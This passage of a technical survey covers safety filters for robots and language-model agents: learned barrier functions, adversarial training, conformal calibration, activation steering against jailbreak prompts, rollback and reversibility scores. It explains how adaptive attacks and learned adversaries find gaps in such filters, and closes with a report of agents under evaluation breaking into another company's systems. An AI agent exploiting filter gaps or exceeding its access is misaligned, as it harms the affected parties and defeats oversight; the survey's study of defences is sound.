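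When either method succeeds, it gives a deterministic guarantee for the equations it checked. Vertovec and colleagues include control limits but no hazard. The same calculation could include a bounded hazard by taking the hazard's worst value where it takes the control's best. All six networks they tested were valid, so the tests don't show how quickly the method finds counterexamples, which many training procedures depend on. In these procedures, the designer trains a network, uses a verifier to find states where it fails, adds those states to the training data and trains again.

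### What 10,000 random samples can establish

If a proof takes too long, an engineer can test the trained network on fresh random states. Suppose the rate condition fails on a share p of the states. The chance that N independent samples all miss those states is (1 − p)^N, which is about one in a million for 10,000 samples and p = 0.14%. So if 10,000 samples show no violation, the engineer can say with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that the condition fails on at most about 0.14% of the states. This bound holds for any network and any number of state variables, and doubling the samples roughly halves it.

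A region that takes up 0.14% of a space can still be large. In a space with six variables, a box one third as wide as the space along every axis takes up 1/729 of the volume, or 0.137%. With the twelve variables of a quadrotor, a box with the same share of the volume could be 58% as wide as the space along every axis.

The share also does not bound the risk when a hazard can steer the system. Suppose a robot must stay in a room 100 m square, and its learned margin fails only in one square metre beside an open door. That square metre is 0.01% of the floor, and 10,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing it. A robot equally likely to be anywhere in the room would spend about nine seconds a day in it. But an untrusted controller that scores better by leaving the room can drive the robot straight to the door, which takes little more than a minute at 2 m/s from any starting point. The controller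 could find the gap in the margin by trial and error during training.

The sampled share predicts how often the margin fails only if the system visits states in the same proportions as the sampler. An optimising hazard changes those proportions by steering the system towards states where the margin fails. More samples make the undetected region smaller but don't stop the hazard from reaching it. The sampled share can also understate the danger. In the scalar example, the rate condition failed on 5% of the set, but the hazard could force the system out of the set from 14% of it.

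### Reachability Barrier Networks

In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) apply statistical testing to whole trajectories instead of single states. They train a network to approximate a Hamilton-Jacobi value function and include the filter's rate γ, where α(h) = γh, as an input, so an operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining the network. On a simple car model with three variables, the network's set overlapped with the grid solution's by about 97%, but wrongly included roughly 2% of the points.

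The main test involved three cars described by nine variables in total, too many for a grid solver. Each car had a fixed speed and a limited turning rate. Training covered a one-second horizon and took about seven hours on one data-centre graphics card.

Kim and colleagues then corrected the network with conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on fresh test cases to bound the error on the next case with a stated probability. For example, if a network overestimates the true margin by at most 5 cm in 99% of the test cases, subtracting 5 cm from its output gives a value that is no larger than the true margin about 99% of the time. They simulated 3 million starting states under the learned safe policy, compared the smallest distance between cars in each simulation with the network's prediction, and set the confidence between 98.5% and 99.5%.

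They next ran the network as a filter on controllers that steered each car towards a goal. The table shows the share of all simulated runs in which the network's rating of the starting state was wrong. The ranges cover three settings of γ.

| Network | Rated safe but collided | Rated unsafe but did not collide |
|---|---|---|
| Standard neural barrier | 28.2–30.8% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Reachability Barrier Network | 0.8–2.2% | 0% |
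| With conformal correction | 0% | 6.8–16.0% |

When the cars followed only the learned safe policy, no start that the uncorrected network rated safe led to a collision. The collisions occurred when goal-seeking controllers drove the cars and the filter intervened only when necessary. These controllers were not designed to cause collisions, but they brought the cars into states where the network's errors mattered. The calibration runs did not include such controllers, so the probability those runs support does not automatically apply to the filter. The absence of collisions after the correction is an empirical result.

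Real robots travelling at 0.4 m/s collided 0.2 times a minute with the new network at its most cautious setting and 1.8 times a minute at its least cautious. With the standard neural barrier, they collided 2.6 and 6.0 times a minute. Some of these collisions happened outside the area that the training covered, but with the new network at its least cautious setting, there were still 0.8 collisions a minute inside it. Each figure is an average over only five minutes of driving.

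The guarantee is probabilistic and requires exchangeability, which means roughly that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Kim and colleagues' model includes control limits but no disturbance, and the filter steers all the cars jointly to avoid collisions. A driver who tried to cause a crash would violate both the model and the exchangeability assumption.

### Learning the hazard instead of the margin

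An engineer can also write the margin by hand and use a network to estimate the hazard. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple margin based on the distance to an obstacle. Its network learns how the robot's real motion differs from the motion predicted by its equations, for example because of wind, and retrains as the robot moves. Conformal prediction, with more weight on recent errors, gives a range around each estimate, and the filter guards against the worst value in that range.

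In simulation, a robot tried to follow a circle of radius 2 m centred on an obstacle of radius 3 m, so the filter had to keep correcting it. An unknown force pulled the robot towards the centre, pushed it away or alternated between the two. The researchers set the range to contain the true force 60% of the time. In ten trials of each setting, the robot never entered the obstacle. With the alternating force, its average distance from the surface was 0.36 m, compared with 1.59 m for a filter that used a worst-case bound estimated from data. With an earlier adaptive method, even after careful tuning, the robot spent 42.5% of the time inside the obstacle.

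In some settings the true force lay outside the predicted range about 40% of the time, yet the robot stayed safe, so the probability guarantee does not explain this record. As with input-to-state safety, a filter can tolerate errors that are small, brief or in a harmless direction. An adversary would aim for errors that are large, sustained and in a harmful direction.

The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. If errors were independent, a range with 90% coverage would have about a 0.003% chance of containing the true value at all 100 steps in one second of control. Real errors are correlated, so the actual probability may be much higher, but it cannot be calculated from the coverage theorem. Measured coverage fell slightly below the 60% target in several settings, to as low as 57%.

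Pan and colleagues derive a stricter range that avoids an approximation in the first one, but it requires a bound on how quickly the true disturbance can change. With this range and the alternating force, the robot that learned online stayed 2.62 m from the obstacle, farther than with the worst-case filter. The stronger proof therefore added more distance than the learning had saved. Pan and colleagues also flew a 38-gram quadrotor past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s, with a coverage target of 90%.

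This method focuses on the hazard but only learns it from recent data, so an opponent can mislead the method just as it can mislead other estimators. The general formulation includes control limits, but the simulated example does not specify a maximum acceleration.

### Barriers that language models propose

A proof of a margin is equally valid whether the margin comes from an engineer, a trained network or a guess. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) use this in *BarrierBench* by asking a language model to write the margin as a formula. Their benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model must also write a controller.

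The framework first looks for a similar solved problem and shows it to the model as an example. A program tests the model's formula on 5,000 sampled states, which quickly eliminates most bad candidates. A solver then tries to prove that the conditions hold for all states. If either check fails, the model gets the failed conditions and any counterexamples, then tries again, first with new coefficients and later with a new form.

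Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems from a single prompt and 90 with the full framework. ChatGPT-4o solved 17 and 46. Of Claude's 90, 49 needed only one attempt after the search for a similar example. The ten problems Claude did not solve involved complicated nonlinear dynamics, including combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. In some, the model found no valid formula, and in others the solver could not finish the proof. Newer models have replaced both, so the success rates are probably out of date, but a better model would not by itself remove the solver's limits.

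One of the solutions is simple enough to check by hand. The system has four variables and no control:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4.5, dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂ − 3, dx₃/dt = −0.5x₃, dx₄/dt = −0.3x₄.

With the sign changed to match the convention used here, the model's margin is

h = 25 − (x₁ − 4.5)² − (x₂ − 1.5)² − x₃² − x₄².

The protected set is a ball of radius 5 around the system's resting point. It contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones. The drift raises the margin by at least 15 per second everywhere on the edge of the set.

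The benchmark has no hazards, but this surplus shows how large a hazard the certificate could withstand. The gradient has size 10 at the edge, so a disturbance that moves the state at speed w lowers the margin by at most 10w a second, and the ball remains invariant for any w up to 1.5. A certificate that barely met its conditions would have no such allowance, and the benchmark does not reward a model for leaving one.

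When the solver succeeds, the guarantee is deterministic. But the framework may replace functions the solver cannot handle with Taylor approximations, and the proof then applies to the original system only if someone bounds the error. The proof also omits control limits. The prompts include a request for realistic actuators and reasonable bounds, but one published four-variable solution allows unlimited control, and its first input can reach 6.7 at the edge of the protected set. An engineer with a weaker actuator would have to repeat the proof with its limit included.

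## Can the fail-safe be trained against a learned adversary?

An optimising hazard can steer a system towards the few states where a learned margin is wrong. Engineers can prepare the fail-safe for such a hazard by training it against a second learner, which is trained to defeat it. In this method, called adversarial reinforcement learning, both policies improve by trial and error in simulation. The method needs a simulator but not the system's equations, and it can handle machines with dozens of state variables, which grid solvers cannot.

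### The training loop

The loop trains three neural networks together. The controller chooses the fail-safe's input u, the adversary chooses the hazard's input d within its bound, and the critic estimates the lowest value that ℓ, the margin to actual harm, will reach from the current step onwards. After each batch of contests, the loop adjusts the critic to fit what happened, the controller to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary to lower it.

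Let Q(x, u, d) be the critic's estimate for a state and a pair of inputs. If a step leads to the state x′, where the two policies would choose u′ and d′, the computer moves the estimate towards

(1 − γ)ℓ(x′) + γ min{ℓ(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′)}.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 1, this target is the lower of the next margin and the estimate for everything after it, which is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs recursion in discrete steps. If the critic then starts at −5 for every state and no margin is lower, its estimate never improves because the minimum is always −5. Discounting mixes in the true margin at every step. With exact updates, errors then shrink by a factor of γ each time, and only one solution remains.

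Discounting also makes the result optimistic, because distant harm counts for less. In the earlier scalar system, the fail-safe cannot recover from x = 6.01, although the full hazard takes 12 seconds to cause harm from there. Suppose the simulator takes ten steps a second and records a margin of −1 from the moment of failure. This state then scores about 2.2 with γ = 0.99, so it looks safe, but about −0.5 with γ = 0.999.

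If training reached the exact solution at every state as γ approached 1, the states that score zero or more would be the recoverable set, and the controller could keep the system in that set against every hazard within the bound. Nobody has proved that neural training reaches that solution. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) trained the three networks together and ranked saved policies by playing them against one another. Most methods of this kind had no proof that training would converge.

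*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a partial proof. Its adversary learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to its best response, and each update to the critic accounts for how both policies will react to that update. If training starts close enough to a local equilibrium, and the adversary learns sufficiently faster, the networks converge to that equilibrium with probability one. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the adversary's weights lowers the score, but a very different attack, such as a push from the other side, might.

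### A weak opponent and a weak fail-safe

Either policy can be poorly trained, and the two failures have opposite effects. The table shows where the edge of the recoverable set would appear to be in the scalar system if the trained policies used only part of their strength.

| Fail-safe's push | Adversary's push | Apparent edge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 (correct) |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
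| 3.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

A weak adversary is dangerous because it makes the fail-safe look dominant in states where it is not. If the fail-safe is weak instead, some recoverable states look unrecoverable. This error reduces operating room but not safety, since an edge at 4 is correct for a fail-safe that pushes only at 3. In the last row, both policies are too weak but the edge is still correct, so matching a known answer doesn't show that either policy is good.

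Testing each controller against adversaries from other training runs can expose the first failure. Wang and colleagues did this with a pendulum that the controller had to swing upright and hold within 10 degrees of vertical. A controller trained with a standard method won 80.25% of its games against its own adversary but only 61.25% against the MAGICS adversary, so a developer who had tested it only against its own adversary would have overrated it.

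The MAGICS adversary was not always stronger than the standard one. When Wang and colleagues built both methods on a different learning algorithm, the standard controller won 53.0% of games against its own adversary and 59.6% against the MAGICS adversary. It is therefore best to score a controller by its worst result against several adversaries, though even that is only an upper limit on its performance against the strongest attack.

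### Checking each action against a predicted opponent

A filter can also test the learned fail-safe while the machine runs, much as a backup-policy filter does. It simulates taking the proposed action for one step and then switching to the learned controller, and checks the resulting path for harm. The result depends on which hazard the simulation includes.

Gameplay filters, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues published in 2025, simulate a contest between the fail-safe controller and a learned adversary that generates the hazard. If the controller loses, the filter blocks the proposed action and the controller takes over. This catches many of the critic's errors, because the filter uses a simulated outcome instead of the critic's estimate. It also works with any simulator that runs faster than real time.

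The check covers only the adversary it simulates. Suppose the learned adversary in the scalar system always pushes right. At x = −6.5, that push helps the fail-safe return the simulated state towards zero, so the filter passes the action. A real hazard that pushed left would carry the system to −10 in 4.2 seconds, even with the fail-safe at full strength. The check also doesn't cover what happens after the simulation ends, or differences between the real machine and the simulator.

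The run-time check in ISAACS is stricter. Hsu and colleagues simulate the learned controller to get a reference path, surround it with a disturbance tube like those used with backup policies, and test the whole tube for collisions. The controller doesn't have to be trusted, because the tube must be safe whatever policy produced the path. If the disturbance bounds used to build the tube are correct, the check covers every disturbance within them for as long as the tube extends. Deriving those bounds requires more knowledge of the machine than a gameplay filter does.

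### A barrier function from the critic

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, a paper from April, use the critic itself as a barrier. Let V(x) be the exact value of a state when both sides play as well as possible. The filter chooses the action u closest to the main controller's proposal that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)).

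The function β sets how much of the value must remain after one step, much as α does for an ordinary control barrier function. With β(r) = 0.9r, a step may reduce the value by at most a tenth.

When Q and V are exact, the best fail-safe action has a worst-case Q equal to V(x), which is at least β(V(x)) as long as β(r) never exceeds r. A permitted action therefore exists at every state in the recoverable set, and any permitted action leads to another state in the set. This guarantee holds for every disturbance within the bound, even if the adversary sees the fail-safe's action first, so it also holds for a fail-safe that cannot observe the hazard.

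The working version replaces the exact functions with networks. Searching for the worst disturbance for every candidate action would take too long, so another network predicts it. Oh and colleagues train this network against controllers saved from many training runs, because the filter may choose actions that the original adversary never faced. They prove that if no small change to the network's weights gives a lower Q, an action that passes against the network also passes against all slightly different versions of it. The result covers only these neighbouring adversaries and does not account for errors in the critic. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the exact theory does not directly apply to the networks, and suggest statistical calibration or simulated contests at run time as additional checks.

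The first test was a pendulum that must not lean more than 60 degrees. At that angle, gravity accelerates it outwards at 8.66 rad/s² and the worst disturbance adds 0.5 rad/s², while the motor can accelerate it inwards at 10 rad/s². This leaves the fail-safe a surplus of 0.84 rad/s² at the limit. The learned safe set nearly matched the grid solution and was much larger than the sets from two hand-designed barriers.

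To stress-test each filter, the researchers froze it and numerically computed the worst disturbance against it. All 20 trajectories stayed safe under every filter, even though one of the hand-designed barriers is not valid under the motor's limit. The test was therefore too easy to distinguish a valid barrier from an invalid one.

The larger test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. The adversary could push on any point of the torso, in any direction, with up to 50 newtons of force. A trial counted as a failure if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The robot failed in 42 of 50 trials without a filter, 31 of 50 with a filter that switches to the learned fail-safe at the last moment, and none of 50 with the new filter. The switching filter alternated rapidly between its two controllers and often kept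 the robot from moving forward.

Zero failures in 50 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, the adversary in the trials was the same network that the filter uses to predict the worst disturbance. The trials therefore show that intervening early works much better than switching late when the filter predicts the disturbance correctly, but not how the robot would fare against an adversary trained to defeat the finished filter.

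### Measuring how much effort an attack needs

A bound on the size of a disturbance still allows the hazard to act at full strength forever. If real disturbances are strong but brief, such a bound must either exclude the peaks or be too cautious the rest of the time. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) limits the total effort instead. For a fixed fail-safe policy, J(x) is the least total disturbance effort that could cause harm from state x. The filter leaves the main controller in charge while J(x) is above a budget D and switches to the fail-safe otherwise.

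In the scalar system, let the fail-safe always push inwards at 4, and measure effort as the strength of a push multiplied by its duration. Beyond |x| = 8, the drift alone overpowers the fail-safe. The attack that needs the least effort is one sudden shove past that point, so J = 8 − |x|. If the adversary has an effort budget of 3, the main controller may run while |x| is below 5. A push of 20 for a tenth of a second uses 2 of that budget and cannot cause harm, although it is 20 times as strong as the earlier analysis allowed. A steady push of 1 uses up the budget in 3 seconds, and the guarantee then ends, although rate dominance would let the fail-safe hold the system within |x| = 6 against that push indefinitely.

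The proof for the exact J follows from its definition. When the state last crosses J = D, causing harm would take at least D more effort, but the hazard has less than D in total. So and colleagues also give a filter that tracks the effort already spent and needs no switch, but it requires measuring the disturbance.

To approximate J, So and colleagues train an adversary to cause failure with as little effort as possible. They improve the fail-safe in a separate training step, then retrain the adversary against the final version. If the adversary misses the attack requiring the least effort, the state looks more robust than it is. If it finds no attack, the method assigns the state a large fixed value. So and colleagues describe the approximation as heuristic, offer no proof that training converges, and say the guarantees do not automatically extend to the learned version.

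Each simulation included a disturbance that was absent from training. In one, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents that moved at 0.9 m/s and sometimes swerved towards it. In another, six agents had to swap places while their actuators lagged behind the commands. The learned filter gave a better trade-off between safety and task completion than filters designed for a bounded disturbance. In the crowd, filters with low bounds allowed too many collisions, and those with high bounds kept the robot from getting across. In the swapping task, the bounded-disturbance filter performed about as well as the learned one when the lag was small, but much worse as the lag increased.

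In a hardware test, a Go2 robot walked between waypoints while a small drone made random turns towards it. The new filter had the highest safety rate of those tested and left the robot closest to its final waypoint after 30 seconds. These tests show that the filter has a useful tolerance of unfamiliar disturbances, but none of them used an adversary that knew the filter and looked for its weak points.

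### Repairing a driving policy

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) trains a recovery policy without any adversary. It adds three networks to an existing neural driving policy and leaves that policy's weights unchanged. The first network estimates whether the original policy will stay safe from the present state. The second estimates whether some correction could bring the car back to a state where the original policy will stay safe before a collision occurs, and how quickly. The third supplies the correction, which the system adds to the original output only when the first estimate is low and the second is high enough.

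Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe if every disturbance leaves it in a state where the original policy is safe or a correction can still succeed. Their model of the car is deterministic, so "can still succeed" means if there are no further disturbances. The theorem does not bound the hazard, and its condition assumes much of what rate dominance is meant to establish. In the scalar system, the fail-safe can recover any state below 8 if no hazard acts. From x = 7, a steady hazard of 1 outpaces the fail-safe and carries the state to 8 in 1.4 seconds, yet the condition holds until the state reaches 8.

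The method was tested on 1,708 simulated scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning, which retrained all of the original policy's weights on the same unsafe scenes.

| | Original policy | Edited policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe among the 244 originally unsafe scenes | 0 | 117 | 111 |
| Safe among the 1,464 originally safe scenes | 1,464 | 1,451 | 871 |
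| Unsafe scenes in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The edited policy repaired 48% of the unsafe scenes but caused 13 new failures, so the total fell by 43%. Retraining repaired almost as many scenes but tripled the total number of failures. Confining corrections to states that need them protects the original policy's skills. The 13 new failures must have come from errors in the learned estimates, which switched on corrections when they weren't needed. With exact estimates, the edited policy would have behaved like the original in those scenes. The 127 scenes that remained unsafe may include some that no correction could have saved.

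In one scene the paper describes, a vehicle pulled out from the side and the original policy braked into a collision. Three short corrections sped the car up instead, and it passed with 0.53 m to spare. Removing either of the first two caused a crash. The other vehicle followed its recorded path, so the scene doesn't test the policy against a driver who reacts to it.

### Correcting a robot arm that imitates people

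*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) applies a similar lowest-score critic to a robot arm that has learned from human demonstrations. The score combines how visible the target object is, how familiar the scene looks and how well the gripper lines up with the object, rather than measuring distance to a collision. The weights on these measures are learned and change with the stage of the task, because the gripper necessarily hides the object during a grasp. The critic estimates the lowest score the arm will reach if the original policy continues.

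Training used about 500 simulated runs per task in a photorealistic copy of the workspace, and about 40% of the runs failed. The researchers moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees, added noise to the robot's behaviour and pushed some runs towards the edge of the estimated safe set. These pushes resemble an adversary's, but they follow the critic's own gradient, so they are unlikely to reveal failures that the critic does not detect at all.

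When a proposed action scores below zero, the filter shifts it in small steps in the direction that raises the score fastest. Ahmed and Begum took this idea from Nagumo's condition but say it is only a heuristic here. Without a model of the robot's dynamics, they cannot check that the corrected action keeps the state inside the set.

The original policy succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs on two tasks, picking up a candy and moving one to a bowl. With the filter, it succeeded in all 200 simulated runs and all 50 real runs of each task. Some of the baseline rates cannot be exact, since 25.0% of 50 runs would be 12.5 successes, but the improvement is much larger than any rounding error.

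Ahmed and Begum also compared the critic with a learned barrier that used the same kind of network but a simpler training target. Both detected dangerous states very well, but the barrier's output was almost flat across most of the unsafe region, so following its gradient fixed only 6.9% of the unsafe actions, compared with 100% for the critic. A margin that detects danger can therefore be of little use for getting out of it. The exact figures are biased toward the critic, because the researchers used the critic's own score to decide whether a correction had worked.

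The filter fails when objects lie outside the range of positions it was trained on, or when the arm starts in a pose very different from those in training. The simulation also somewhat overestimates how well contact will work, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

### Which hazards does each guarantee cover?

The proofs in these works mostly concern exact functions, while the machines run on trained networks. The table separates the two.

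| Work | What the proof covers | What supports the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Every hazard in the bound, for as long as a valid tube extends | The same check, at run time |
| Wang and colleagues (*MAGICS*) | Adversaries close to the trained one, at a local equilibrium | Games against several trained adversaries |
| Gameplay filters | The simulated opponent, while the simulation lasts | The same check, at run time |
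| Oh and colleagues | Every hazard in the bound, with the exact value function | Trials against the trained adversary |
| So and colleagues | Every hazard within the effort budget, with the exact J | Test cases |
| Guan and Li | Disturbances that leave the car recoverable | Test cases |
| Ahmed and Begum | No set of hazards | Test cases within the training range |

Only the tube check in ISAACS covers every hazard in the bound while a trained policy is in use, because it does not rely on the training. The other way to get that coverage is to verify the networks after training, which is much harder for a robot with 36 state variables than for the small systems verified so far.

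An easier test would be to freeze the finished filter and train a new adversary against the whole system, including the main controller. Oh and colleagues did the numerical equivalent for their pendulum but not for the four-legged robot. If the new adversary wins, the filter has a gap, and the winning attack shows where it is. If the adversary loses, the filter may be sound or the adversary may be too weak. More training runs can make a weak adversary a less likely explanation, but they can't rule it out.

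## Does the comparison apply to language-model agents?

A robot's simulator tracks the positions and speeds that determine whether the robot falls. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, chooses actions such as running a command or making a purchase, and reads the results. Whether its actions cause harm depends on files, bank accounts and people, but the agent receives information about these only as text.

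### Translating the terms

The table shows what each part of the comparison could mean for such an agent.

| Term | Counterpart in an agent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far, the model's internal activations and the outside world | A full reading of the outside world |
| Safety margin | Usually a score learned from examples | Proof that a positive score means no harm |
| Fail-safe | A component that edits or replaces the proposed action | A known limit on what it can repair |
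| Hazard | Prompts, tool results and the model's own choices | A bound on the damage from one step |

The missing bound matters more for an agent than for a vehicle, which an engineer can check at the edge of its safe set alone. An agent acts in separate steps, and one step can take it from well inside the set to well outside. A filter therefore has to test each action a at every state x:

h(x) − D(x, a) ≥ 0,

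where D(x, a) is the largest drop in the margin that the action and the worst admissible hazard can cause in that step.

D is easy to bound when an agent acts only through a narrow tool. If a payment tool rejects anything above $20 and the agent has no other way to spend money, one step lowers a budget margin by at most $20. This limit plays the same role as the width of the tank's inlet pipe. An agent that can run any command or write to anyone has no such limit. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) and *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) are two detailed attempts to apply control theory to language models, but neither gives a general bound on how far one step can lower the true margin.

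### Recovering where other guardrails refuse

A guardrail checks a language model's inputs or outputs and usually blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Pandya and colleagues object that blocking is not always safe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act lets the car hit it. In the terms used for vehicles, refusing sets the restoration rate to zero while the drift continues.

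The ReGuard guardrail estimates the lowest safety margin the agent will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. ReGuard learns this value with the same discounted recursion as the robot controllers trained against an adversary, but it takes the state as text. A small language model turns the text into an internal representation and rates the possible actions. During training, the simulator supplies the true margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. ReGuard allows a proposed action if the action's rating is positive and otherwise replaces it with one of its own.

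The exact value function would identify the agent's viability kernel if the internal representation determines the state of the world. ReGuard only approximates that function, and nobody has proved a bound on the approximation error. The kernel also does not account for adversaries, such as a hostile web page or prompt.

In the main test, the guardrail steered a simulated car past obstacles using written descriptions of the scene. The table compares the guardrail with other ways of choosing every action.

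| Method | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Newer models might do better without training, but the gap between the second and third rows does not depend on them and shows the benefit of learning from outcomes instead of from another model's judgements. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail.

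Pandya and colleagues also trained a conventional guardrail that predicted whether the next action would cause a crash and stopped the simulation if so. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because a simulation can stop where a real car would keep moving. Giving it a recovery policy barely raised the number of safe arrivals. The guardrail had learned to detect the edge of the safe set rather than the edge of the recoverable set, so it often intervened when the car could no longer avoid a crash.

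A shopping task shows the same distinction without any physics. The agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose a cart costs $95 and its five most expensive items cost $12, $10, $9, $8 and $7. Removing all five leaves $49. If the agent first removes a $2 item, the total falls, which looks like progress, but removing the four most expensive items then leaves $54. The agent can no longer meet the budget, even though checkout is still four steps away.

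ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. ReGuard's base model succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence, but in this task, unlike most agent tasks, anyone can calculate the margin exactly.

In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent-sounding advice. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could find a safe action. All three tasks had simulators that reported the true outcome, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks lack such a simulator.

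### Steering the model's activations

Tran and colleagues apply a barrier function inside the model. They collect the activations at one layer while the model writes safe and unsafe responses, and train a network b to give positive scores to activations from the safe responses. They give every token, or word fragment, the label of the whole response, so a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the response later becomes harmful.

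While the model writes, their method checks the score at each token. If the score is negative, the method changes the activations as little as possible while satisfying

∇b·u ≥ −αb,

where u is the movement of the activations from one token to the next. Under a local approximation of that movement, Tran and colleagues prove that activations inside the learned set stay there and those outside return exponentially. With α = 0.01, the value in their main tests, halving the score's deficit could take 69 tokens.

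The proof assumes very little about the score. The approximation lets u take any value, so the restoration rate is unlimited wherever the score has a non-zero gradient. Rate dominance then holds for almost any smooth function, including one that measures politeness. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* reaches a similar result in a continuous-time model, where controlling the first token alone makes any function that meets mild assumptions a control barrier function. Satisfying the barrier condition is therefore not evidence that a score measures harm. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended property and is not a strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

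The researchers tested steering against harmful text by attacking four models with prompts designed to elicit it. A separate classifier judged the responses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without and with steering.

| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
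| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

The training data came from the same nine standard attacks used in the test, although the harmful requests in the test were new. The adaptive attack was not used in training and optimised its prompts against the defended model, which makes it more like the hazard in a worst-case guarantee. Its success rate ranged from under 2% to over 50%, and for Gemma it varied widely between runs.

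Stronger steering lowers this rate but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α to 1 cut adaptive success to 2.7%, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts, up from 28% without steering, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Even at α = 0.01, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, while the other three models lost less than two points.

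Other methods also rely on a score that can differ from the actual harm. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) filters the predicted token and uses the output of an existing evaluation model as the margin. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a statistical bound on risk, but it uses a guardrail model to define what counts as risky.

### Taking text back

Text that nobody has read and no tool has acted on is completely reversible, because a program can delete the last fifty tokens and return the model to exactly its earlier state. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this by holding recent tokens in a buffer while a guard model checks them. If the guard model detects a problem, the system goes back and tries again.

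Deciding how far to go back is difficult. If the preceding paragraph has already committed the model to a harmful answer, the model may write another version of that answer after one sentence is deleted. *RBCBF* treats a violation as the result of risk that accumulates over the text, and uses the accumulated risk to choose where to return to. It then adjusts the probabilities of the next tokens to satisfy several rules at once. Choosing the return point this way resembles retreating to the recoverable set instead of the last state that looked harmless.

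In tests with adversarial prompts, *RBCBF* produced fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods and substantially reduced repeat violations. These empirical results are about text and don't bound the consequences of a harmful passage that gets through. Rollback has no effect once a person has read the text or a tool has carried out the command.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Let the safety margin for a valuable file be the number of copies minus one. A backup program might restore this margin at a thousand copies a second, but it needs a copy to work from. If an agent deletes the only copy, the margin drops from 0 to −1 in a single step and the restoration rate falls to zero at the same moment. However fast the fail-safe is, it can prevent this harm only by acting before the deletion.

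The test h(x) − D(x, a) ≥ 0 handles this case if it runs before the action. Deleting a copy has D = 1, so the filter permits it when two copies exist and blocks it when only one does. The filter can also raise the margin before a deletion. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before any deletion, overwrite or configuration change, so that the system can restore the earlier state. In this example, the snapshot raises the margin to 1, so the filter can permit the deletion, provided the agent can't delete the snapshot too.

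Snapshots can restore only what the system controls. *Parallax* concedes that sent emails, published messages and calls to outside services may be irreversible, and recommends human approval for them. Snapshots also don't help with confidentiality, since restoring a password file doesn't remove a copy that a stranger has already made.

The test requires a number for how far the safety margin could drop, but most current work uses a category instead. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns each action a class, ranging from actions that leave the world unchanged to actions with no practical remedy. It also computes a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1 for a whole task. A high ratio may help with planning, but it can't replace a check on each action, because one deletion among a hundred harmless steps can use up the safety margin.

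*POLAR* (2026) gives tool calls a numerical score. An action with a true inverse keeps its full score, while one that needs compensation loses a fraction. If cancelling a booking incurs a loss of 0.1, an initial score of 1 becomes 0.9. Irreversible actions and those with outside effects score zero. The method combines a hard gate with a running total of losses, because small losses add up. With a margin of $100, two payments of $40 are acceptable, but a third would exceed the margin.

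These scores measure how completely someone could reverse an action, not how much harm it would do. For example, an email thanking a colleague and an email leaking a trade secret are both irreversible. A filter that blocks both is safe but hard to work with. If the filter instead lets an agent decide which emails are harmless, safety again depends on a learned judgement.

### How long a response can take

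An incident in July 2026 shows how long the reaction delay can be for such agents. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. On 20 July it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, informed Hugging Face and began containment.

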